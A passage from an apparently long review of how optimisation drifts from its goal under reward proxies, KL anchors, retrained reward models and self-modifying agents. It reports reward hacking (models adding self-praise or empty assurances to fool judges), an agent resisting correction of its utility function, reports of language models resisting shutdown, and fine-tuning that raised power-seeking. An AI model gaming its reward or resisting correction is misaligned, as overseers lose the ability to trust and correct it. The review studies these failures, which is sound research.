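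They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts and tracked its KL divergence from the starting policy. Under PPO the divergence never levelled off and finished at 54.0, compared with 40.9 under SPO, another method that pushes back, and 39.5 under ANO. A separate language model rated ANO's summaries an average of 0.83 points higher than PPO's on a ten-point scale, with no clear difference between ANO and SPO.

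Zhang and colleagues call these results suggestive because they ran each method only once. The test is also small by current standards. It still illustrates how far a model can drift from its starting point under a rule meant to restrain each update. Better restraint reduced the final divergence by only about a quarter.

Small changes also accumulate within a single response, because each token affects everything the model writes after it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, applied the classical error bound to a response of 4,096 tokens. With a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the bound allows an error of up to 1,677 in the estimated improvement, even though the reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound grows with the square of the response's length.

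Li and colleagues' tighter bounds reduce the figure to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about total variation. Both figures assume that the divergence of the whole response is only 0.01. An error of 4.1 is still four times the full range of the reward, although Li and colleagues present their guarantees as the first meaningful ones for long responses. The divergence of the whole response would have to be about 0.00015 for the KL-based bound to fall below 1 in this example.

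A limit on the average divergence can't replace a limit on the largest divergence. Suppose the new policy differs from the old only after one rare piece of text, where the divergence is 1. If that text appears once in a million responses, the average divergence is one millionth, yet the policy behaves very differently whenever the text appears. Li and colleagues therefore check every token and leave the whole response out of the update if the divergence at any token exceeds the limit.

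*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits both the divergence of each token and the weighted average divergence of the response so far. The per-token limit is stricter for early tokens, since more of the response depends on them. As a simplified example with equal weights, suppose each token may diverge by at most 0.02 and the average so far may not exceed 0.005. If the first 99 tokens average 0.005, the next one can diverge by only 0.005, but if they did not diverge at all, it can diverge by the full 0.02.

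The budget reduces the maximum divergence over 1,000 tokens from 20 to 5, which shrinks the theoretical error bound by the same factor of four. Mao and colleagues report the best average scores for the method on three years of competition problems across several model sizes. But they measure divergence from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. The next batch comes from a newer policy and starts with a fresh budget, so the method limits how much divergence accumulates within a response but not over the whole of training.

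### Fixed, moving and reset anchors

The policy from which a method measures and penalises movement is its *anchor*. With the starting policy π₀ as a fixed anchor, training maximises

V(π) − β·KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) is the divergence of π from π₀ and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the start, the divergence is zero and the objective equals V(π₀). If no step lowers the objective, then V(π) − β·KL(π, π₀) is always at least V(π₀), and rearranging gives

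KL(π, π₀) ≤ (V(π) − V(π₀))/β.

If the total reward for a response lies in a range of width w, the divergence cannot exceed w/β, however many steps the process takes. Improving at each step also limits the distance here because the evaluation includes the distance, as the evaluation with a peak did.

The limit may still be too loose to help. With w = 1 and β = 0.05 it is 20 nats, and Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on total variation once the divergence reaches 2 nats. To get a useful limit from this argument alone, β would have to be more than 0.5.

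The penalty can also block improvement that people want. As the policy improves, it moves away from the fixed reference model, and the growing penalty eventually outweighs any further gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the stale reference model problem. The obvious solution is to update the reference model.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two ways to move the anchor in TR-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). A soft update moves the anchor a small part of the way towards the current policy at each step. A hard update replaces the anchor with the current policy every τ steps. In the paper's tests, ordinary DPO raised the probability of responses unlike those in the training data, while TR-DPO lowered it. ProRL (2025), a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, also resets its anchor at intervals.

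Updating the anchor removes the limit on total distance. In the example with errors of 0.01 and a 5% pull, a fixed anchor kept the process within 0.2 units of its start. Over 10,000 steps, the process moves 2 units if the anchor jumps to the current state every 1,000 steps, and about 20 if it jumps every 100. If the anchor instead moves 1% of the way towards the current state at each step, the process moves about 17 units. If the anchor is always the previous state, nothing pulls the process back and it moves 100 units.

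For a single decision, the effect of resetting the anchor of a KL penalty can be calculated exactly. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the starting probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the anchor is reset to that policy and training repeats, the same factor applies again. After K complete rounds, the total factor is exp(K·r(y)/β), the same as a fixed anchor would give with a penalty of β/K. Ten rounds at the full penalty therefore produce the same policy as one round at a tenth of it.

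The chatbot's three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5 and proxy rewards of 0, 5 and 4. It starts with an equal probability of giving each response, and β is 5.

| Rounds completed | KL divergence from start | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.78 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 4.25 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 4.71 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 4.88 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 4.98 | 1.07 |

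One reset improves the result because the original penalty was slightly too strong. Further resets lead to overoptimisation, even though β never changes and each round appears to limit change as much as the one before. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, since a reset lets optimisation continue for longer.

Some arguments for a moving anchor concern the accuracy of the update, not drift. *BPO* (2024) argues that when a model learns from freshly collected responses, the anchor should be the policy that collected them, because a static anchor ties the model to a policy that is no longer producing the data. The classical theorem also uses the previous policy, because L is accurate only near the policy whose state visits it assumes. But *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that the previous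 policy can be a poor guide, and that constraining updates around a different policy can break the guarantee of improvement. So its method keeps the limit around the previous policy and adds a second limit around another policy.

Developers can similarly limit each update for accuracy and separately limit distance from the starting policy to control drift. Removing the limit on total distance is risky. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which policies without the KL constraint were prone to severe degeneration, with extreme probabilities for some outputs.

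If the anchor has to move, developers can limit the number of times they reset it. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy that stays within 0.05 of its anchor in each of six stages ends within 0.3 of the starting policy. A seventh stage would need approval from someone who has compared the current policy with the starting policy, because comparing it with the latest anchor can't reveal the accumulated change. Some developers instead return to the starting policy each time they retrain a model.

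### What an anchor cannot do

The limit of w/β assumed that the reward has a limited range. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed distributions describes what can happen when the range is unlimited. Suppose the proxy is true utility plus an error, and the starting policy produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. A new policy could raise that probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward.

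| Size of error t | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 100,000,000 |

The KL divergence shrinks as the errors become more extreme, so this strategy remains attractive at every value of β. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the second row changes it by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the starting policy.

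The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the result describes a possible failure rather than one found in existing models. Capping the reward restores the limit on divergence but doesn't make the proxy accurate below the cap. An output can still be harmful enough to matter even if it is so rare that it adds little divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) instead use the *chi-squared divergence* in the last column as the penalty. It is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over all outcomes, where Q is the starting distribution and P the new one. Dividing by Q heavily penalises raising the probability of an outcome that was extremely rare. They also compare occupancy measures, while the usual penalty compares action probabilities.

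The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the first determines whether it spends the rest of its time in a safe room or a dangerous one. Raising the chance of the dangerous room from 1% to 50% changes only the first decision, so the KL divergence averaged over all the actions is about 0.0016. In the occupancy measure, the average share of time spent in the dangerous room rises from about 1% to about 50%.

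A short argument explains why the chi-squared penalty can protect true reward. Measure the true reward and the proxy in standard deviations from their means under the starting policy, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which must be positive. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can change the mean of that remainder by at most √χ². If the average proxy reward rises by g, the true reward therefore changes by at least

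(g − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ²)/ρ.

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. The same proxy gain at a divergence of 4 could come with a true loss of 0.25. The penalty therefore favours policies with a large proxy gain relative to their divergence.

The argument requires both rewards to have finite variance under the starting policy, so it does not apply when the errors have tails heavy enough to make their variance infinite. Using it also requires estimating ρ, and a small sample could miss the rare outputs that matter most.

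Every fixed anchor also preserves the faults of the starting policy. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a subtle bias, and the reward model gives biased and unbiased answers the same scores. Under the exact form of the KL penalty, 30% of the trained model's answers will still be biased. Reducing that share to 1% requires cutting the odds of a biased answer by a factor of about 42, so the reward for unbiased answers must be higher by β ln 42, or about 3.7β. A stronger anchor therefore requires a stronger reward signal to correct the same fault. If the starting policy never gives some good answer, no reward can make the trained policy give it.

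The chi-squared penalty discourages rare behaviour even more strongly, including rare good behaviour. An anchor is most useful when people have already checked the starting policy against the reference and want to keep what they found.

### Side effects and the choice of baseline

The same choice arises when designers want to keep an agent from disturbing its surroundings. They can penalise side effects by comparing the world with a *baseline*, but they have to decide what that baseline should be. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) examined three options. A household robot illustrates what can go wrong with each.

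The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the robot began. Every later change counts against the robot, including changes other people make. When the residents eat the food in the fridge, the world moves away from its starting state, so the robot has a reason to lock the fridge.

The *inaction baseline* is how the world would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a penalty based on this kind of comparison in 2017. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, the penalty grows as the likely states of the world move further from those that would have been likely if the agent had not existed. The residents would have eaten the food anyway, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to stop them.

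But suppose the robot earns a reward for putting out a kitchen fire. Without the robot, the house would have burned down, so the surviving house counts as a large side effect. Once it has collected the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by letting the house burn. This baseline also requires predicting what the world would be like without the robot, and that prediction becomes less reliable the longer the robot has been there.

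The *stepwise-inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything that has already happened. After the fire is out, doing nothing leaves it out, so the robot gains nothing by starting another. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot turns on a tap over a blocked sink, the immediate change is a little running water. When the kitchen floods an hour later, it would have flooded even if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the damage doesn't count as a side effect. Turning off the tap would count as one, because it changes what would otherwise happen.

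Designers can catch the flood by comparing predictions of the future when the robot turns on the tap, if its model of the world is good enough to foresee the flood. Slow accumulation needs a different remedy. A robot that moves a cupboard one centimetre a day can stay within a limit on each step and still eventually block the door. Anchoring to the previous policy has this weakness, and a starting-state baseline would catch the drift. A designer could use the starting state for things that only the robot moves, such as the cupboard, and one of the inaction baselines for things that residents change too.

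Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what a perfect constraint of this kind would achieve. In Proposition 2, they assume that the agent in their resource model keeps every attribute that the proxy omits exactly at its starting value. The designers define the proxy as the true utility of a state in which the included attributes can vary and the omitted ones have those starting values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, and overoptimisation is impossible.

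In the recommendation example, if diversity and well-being stay at their starting value of 6, the system can raise revenue and engagement from 3 to about 3.7 each, which raises true utility from 18 to 19.5. Without this constraint, true utility fell to 14.1. The best state scores 20, so the constraint gives up some of the possible gain. The guaranteed floor of 4 discussed earlier did slightly better, reaching 19.7, because it left more room for useful trade-offs.

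As with policies, the result depends on the starting point. If revenue and engagement started at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3, utility would again start at 18. The constraint would then hold diversity and well-being at 3, and utility could rise only to 18.8, although most of the available improvement would come from raising those two attributes.

The proposition also assumes that the designers value the included attributes correctly and that the agent can keep all the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that those others are presumably numerous and unknown, which is why the proxy omitted them. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting how much the agent changes the world as a whole, which requires a baseline but not a list of attributes.

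## Changing the evaluation during the process

An anchor limits how far a process can follow a faulty evaluation, but it does not correct the fault. People can also change the evaluation during the process, for example by retraining a reward model or revising a metric. This can keep optimisation useful for much longer than any fixed proxy would, as long as each new evaluation is meant to measure the same reference. The danger is that the evaluation starts to shift towards whatever the process produces.

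### Replacing the proxy at intervals

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model, a process raises the attributes its proxy includes by taking resources from attributes the proxy omits. They extend the model so that, at fixed intervals of length δ, a human reviews everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the process off.

Reviews alone do not help if the process can waste resources, because it might raise an included attribute at a rate of ε while lowering an omitted one at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is small enough, true utility falls no matter how soon the next review comes, so switching the process off immediately is still the safest choice (Proposition 3).

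To rule out this kind of waste, they assume that the process is *efficient*. It moves to a new state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. An efficient recommendation system can reduce community well-being only if doing so makes room for more revenue.

At each review, the human builds a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most true utility per unit of resources in the current state. The proxy is the true utility that these attributes would give if all the others kept their present values. By Theorem 3, if every included attribute is strictly more sensitive than every omitted one, then any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays within some neighbourhood of the current state. Such a change moves resources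 to where they add more true utility, and the gain is roughly proportional to the size of the move. Sensitivities change as resources move, but the possible loss from this grows with the square of the move's size, so it is negligible for small moves.

The theorem implies a speed limit, given in Proposition 4. A process with speed at most v travels at most vδ between reviews. If every state within that distance lies in the safe neighbourhood, true utility stays above its level at the last review.

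The safe distance shrinks as the state improves. In the example with happiness x and beauty y, a process at (2, 4) can raise x by almost 2 before true utility falls back to its starting level. At (3, 3.58), it can raise x by only about 0.6. As the process approaches the best state, the human therefore has to review it more often or slow it down.

The guarantee can also stop applying before true utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the proxy for the recommendation system can include at most two attributes, and the process reaches a state where revenue, engagement and diversity are each 4.62 and well-being is 6. Three attributes are now equally sensitive, so any proxy that includes one or two of them leaves out another that is just as sensitive. True utility is 19.86, compared with a maximum of 20 and the 14.1 that resulted from never changing the proxy. By Proposition 5, true utility converges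 to its maximum if each proxy is built from the most and least sensitive attributes while the rest are held constant, provided that true utility is concave and the resource function is convex.

Neth objects that people who could carry out the scheme would have little need for a proxy. They would have to be able to measure every attribute, since any of them might have to enter the proxy at some point, and to know each attribute's sensitivity, which depends on true utility. Proposition 5 also requires the process to hold constant some attributes that people may be unable to measure.

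This is a strong objection to the exact scheme, but it is weaker when good measurements exist and are too slow or expensive to make at every step. A platform can't survey its users after every recommendation, but it could survey them every few months and use the results to decide what the next proxy should include.

Neth's fallback, which he calls "chill optimization", requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. People build the best proxy they can, stop the system as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then try to build a better proxy. This may never reach the best state, and it may not even improve on the starting state, because true utility could fall immediately. It also assumes that people will be able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

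### Retraining the reward model

Language model developers do something similar when they retrain the reward model each round on new judgements of the latest model's responses, which the old reward model was most likely to score wrongly.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four rounds of this process with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training from feedback. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

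| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward model | Newest only, the average or lowest score from all models so far, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference |
| Where the policy starts | The original starting policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The original starting policy was most reliable |

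When each round restarted from the starting policy, all three ways of using the data kept the gold score positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergences. In the first round, the score had fallen below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. Using only the newest data gave the reward model no more judgements than it had in the first round, so collecting judgements on the latest outputs evidently helps. Pooling worked even better, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round it also used four times as much data, so the experiment doesn't show that old judgements are more useful than the same number of new ones.

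The choice of reward model mattered more when the proxies were larger. When the proxies had 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score from all the models so far nearly matched pooled data by the fourth round.

Returning to the starting policy each round discards what the previous policy learned, which limits how much many rounds can achieve. But continuing from the latest policy was much worse: those runs overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's output, which would leave even a better reward model with few good responses to reinforce. Blending the previous round's initial and final policies improved results steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. In both alternatives to restarting, the anchor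 moves with the policy, so distance from the starting policy accumulates over the rounds.

Even with the best choices, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, by which time the gains had largely levelled off. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but their full distributions still diverged at high KL values, which the averages partly hid.

More rounds of retraining might not produce a stable reward model. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's outputs, leaves it unchanged. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. For example, if two responses score 5.0 and 4.9, lowering the first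 score by 0.2 changes which response the best policy gives.

These models are very small by current standards. The experiment also had an advantage that real projects lack, because the same gold model supplied the labels in every round, so each new proxy estimated the same target. Human raters can change their standards between rounds, and a new reward model might then predict their judgements more accurately while moving further from the reference.

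### Agents that can change their own goals

In these schemes, people decide when to change the evaluation. An agent that can modify itself might make that decision instead. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that at each step chooses both an action and the utility function it will use from then on. Whether the agent has a reason to change that function depends on how it values the future.

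Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value of 1. Suppose playing properly earns an average of 0.5 per move and the discount factor is 0.9. The total value of continuing to play is then 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well, and its moves would earn 0.1 each by the original function.

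| How the agent judges its future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| By its present function, assuming that its behaviour stays the same | 5 | 5 |
| By its present function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues call the agent in the top row hedonistic and prove that replacing its utility function with a constant 1 is always an optimal choice for it. The agent in the middle row is indifferent, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the agent in the bottom row, which they call realistic, has a reason to keep its present function. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version it creates will also act optimally by the original function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

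This protects against drift, but it protects a mistaken utility function just as well. If the designers find an error and try to correct it, the agent has a reason to resist, because a corrected successor would do worse by the agent's current function. As argued earlier, results judged by a standard can't justify replacing that standard, and here the agent can act to prevent the replacement. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent would have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, so the agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win after every move.

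The proof assumes a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) found that the result no longer holds for agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. The ability to self-modify can then cause an exponential decline in performance and gradually misalign an agent that was aligned at first. This happens because a slightly bad change leaves the next decision to a slightly worse agent.

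### Measuring from the first model

To detect gradual drift in a system that revises its own work, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the first model instead of the preceding one. In each cycle, the language model Qwen3-8B answers a task, the framework evaluates the response, and the feedback becomes part of the next prompt.

Their Goal Drift Index compares the current response with the original one. It is a weighted sum of four measures, each between 0 and 1:

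GDI = 0.38·(change in meaning) + 0.29·(change in the distribution of responses) + 0.21·(change in structure) + 0.12·(change in vocabulary).

The framework measures the difference in meaning between two responses by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and taking half of one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Structure covers features such as length and the number of lines. The researchers chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to match human labels of drift on a small calibration set. The process stops if the index exceeds the threshold, if a response satisfies none of the task's constraints, or if quality appears too likely to fall back. It also stops after three cycles with almost no change in quality, or after 20 cycles in total.

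They tested the framework on 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that invite false answers.

| | Initial quality | Final quality | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, so truthfulness improved least and drifted most. This suggests that repeated revision is riskier when a fluent answer can be mistaken for a true one.

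Measuring from the first model is sound, but the evidence for the rest of the framework is weak. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without monitoring, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduced drift. They give the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the size of the calibration set as both 6 tasks and 18. Because the improvement comes from prompts, the results also provide little evidence about systems that retrain themselves or rewrite their own code.

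Like KL divergence, the index measures change, whether good or bad. Correcting a wrong solution can raise it, while adding the word "not" to a safety instruction may barely affect it. If a new response's meaning is unrelated to the original's (a cosine of zero), that adds only 0.19 to the index, less than half the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't reveal a fault the first model already had.

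### Models that grade themselves

SAHOO scores quality against reference solutions that the model did not write. Many developers would like to do without these because correct answers are expensive to collect. The most extreme alternative is to reward a model for responses to which it already assigns high probability. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one such method, in which the reward is the response's log-probability under the current model.

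Suppose a model is trained with such a reward on a question with two possible answers, and it starts by giving the correct one 60% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength 1, measured from the current model in each round, the best policy is the current one with both probabilities squared and rescaled to sum to 1. After three rounds, the model gives the correct answer 96% of the time. If it had started at 40%, it would end at 4%. The process makes the model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the model already favoured the correct answer.

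Asking the model to check its answers can add information, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability of it replying "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as that of a model trained with the true answers.

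They then continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Both made the judge more likely to output "Yes".

The collapse does not appear to result from the judge changing along with the model. In shorter runs, Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between the live judge and a frozen copy of the original. With two other frozen models as judges, accuracy also peaked and then declined. A fixed evaluation can have weaknesses that a policy has time to learn. Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse either, because the model found patterns that most of them accepted.

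Giving the judge correct answers worked much better. With answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with only 1%, it declined slightly. This experiment covers one small model and problems with definite answers, but it suggests that a small amount of reliable information can prevent substantial drift.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. The models learned to insert praise for their own predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The fix was to base part of the reward on a program that checks outputs with a definite right answer. Praise doesn't increase that part, but a judge's biases can still affect the rest.

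A frozen judge does not always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's confidence using answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used it to train a new policy. The paper checked 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that was not used in the reward. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not grow. The typical error in the judge's confidence was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler judge built on the same model. Longer training might still have exposed a weakness, since the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw came late.

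### What has to stay outside the loop

A changing evaluation stays tied to a fixed reference only if some of its information comes from a source that the process cannot influence. Verified answers are the clearest example. Developers can use some in training to correct the reward, and keep others hidden to detect when the reward has gone wrong. The same answers can't safely serve both purposes, because a policy may do well on the cases it trains on and badly elsewhere. The policy also shouldn't be able to tell which cases have verified answers, or it could learn to behave differently on them.

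The number of hidden answers determines how small a fall in accuracy people can detect. With 100 answers, a fall from 90% to 70% would be obvious, but a fall to 88% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting that smaller fall reliably takes about 2,000 answers.

For qualities with no answer key, such as tact, verdicts people recorded before the process started can serve the same purpose. Each replacement judge should be tested against those verdicts as well as against its predecessor. If each new judge agrees with the previous one on 98% of cases, the tenth replacement could disagree with the first judge on 20% of cases.

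People outside the process also need to keep the power to stop it or change the evaluation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees depend on this power, and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has a reason to take it away. The system should therefore not be able to edit the hidden answers, the saved copy of the first model or the code that calculates its score, or to choose which of its outputs people check.

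## Measuring drift in trained models and long-running agents

A saved copy of the first model helps to detect drift only if people compare later versions with it. Suppose developers test each checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) and set an alarm to sound when its score is more than 1 point below the previous checkpoint's. If the score falls by 0.5 points each time, the alarm never sounds, even though the score has fallen by 20 points after 40 checkpoints. If the alarm instead compares each score with the starting model's, using the same threshold, it sounds at the third checkpoint, when the score has fallen by 1.5 points.

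### Telling a small fall from noise

Real scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, and developers measure it with 1,000 questions each time. If they draw new questions for each test, the standard error of the difference (roughly how much it varies by chance) is about 1.8 points, so they couldn't distinguish the fall from chance. A fixed test set removes the variation that comes from drawing different questions. If 3% of its questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the standard error is only 0.7 points. Matching that precision with new questions would take more than six times as many. But a fixed set can leak into the training data, and the score may then stay high while the model gets worse.

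An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out zero change. A small evaluation rarely provides enough data to do that, so finding no significant change is weak evidence that the model is the same. In an *equivalence test*, developers choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and call the model equivalent only if the data rule out both a fall and a rise of that size. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie inside the margin.

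| Measured change | Standard error | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1 | −4.1 to −0.9 | Change found | Equivalent |
| −2.5 | 3 | −7.4 to +2.4 | No change found | Indeterminate |

The second row is the dangerous case because a hasty reader of the significance test would conclude that nothing had changed. As in the opening example, the comparison has to be with the starting model.

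A *cumulative-sum test* combines evidence from many checkpoints. At each checkpoint, developers take the shortfall from the starting score x₀, subtract a small allowance k, and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (x₀ − xₜ) − k).

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Random highs and lows mostly cancel out, but a persistent shortfall keeps adding to S, even if it is too small to notice at any single checkpoint.

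Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's true score drops by 1 point and stays there. An alarm triggered by a single score 3 points below the start takes 44 checkpoints to sound, on average. A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one per 940 checkpoints instead of one per 740. These figures assume that the noise is independent and normally distributed and that developers know the starting score precisely, so testing the starting model several times helps. In the opening example, where the score has no noise, the cumulative sum would sound at the sixth checkpoint instead of the third because it is set to tolerate noise.

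### Side effects of training for one task

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used an equivalence test with a 5-point margin to find out how training a model for one task changes the rest of its behaviour. They took four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained each on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of each model's behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing with users who are wrong, endorsing stereotypes, accepting correction or shutdown, and following formatting instructions.

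They compared two training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has the model write its own solutions and rewards those that pass a program's correctness check. The table covers 60 pairings of a model with an alignment measure, with results averaged over the two tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
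|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning improved 28 of the 60 results and worsened 30. The changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, so an overall average would have shown little of this. The biggest changes were mostly in safety and in the model's attitudes to control, such as a preference for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

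All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the largest model, which resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up facts more often. The reinforcement learning runs used lower learning rates, fewer updates and a weak KL penalty, so the kind of training may not explain the whole difference between the methods. The rewards came from programs that check answers, and a faulty reward model could produce much more drift.

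Early stopping would have helped little with fine-tuning, because the side effects appeared about as early as the gains. One model's score for following instructions had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested, more than 60% of the 11.8-point loss at the last. Sycophancy sometimes worsened early and then partly recovered, so stopping early could have left a model near its worst.

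A model's score can recover without the model returning to its original state. Elcock and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity on contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and measured the distance between the average activity for each kind. Fine-tuning reduced this distance for several behaviours. The models kept growing more different internally from their starting versions, even while some scores recovered.

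Changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value. Developers might therefore use this internal measure as an extra warning sign, but they would have to calibrate it for each behaviour because the correlation was positive for some and negative for others.

Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning reduced the drift. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points and the number of shifted results from 32 to 13 out of 112. Like any fixed anchor, the penalty pulled behaviour back toward the starting model whether a change was good or bad, so it also removed some improvements.

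Even with that penalty, 53 of the 112 results were indeterminate, partly because some of the tests were too small. Two of them used only 250 prompts. At that size, with a rate near 50% and the two sets of answers treated as independent, a 90% interval extends about 7 points either side of the measured change. The test therefore cannot show equivalence within 5 points, even if the model has not changed.

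### Agents under pressure

An agent's behaviour can also change without any training, as its *context* grows. The context is the text the model can see, including its instructions, incoming messages and its own earlier actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one quarter of trading, and the available shares forced a choice between the two goals.

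In one experiment, the agents spent 30 steps receiving news and messages that favoured the other goal. Employees and investors complained about the fund's direction, articles praised its competitors, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. Once an agent began to drift, it also saw articles approving of the change. The material contained no direct instruction to change goals.

In another experiment, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. The fund reached a target size after 2 to 64 steps, and the agent had to detect this and switch back to cutting emissions. Some runs added pressure to keep pursuing profit.

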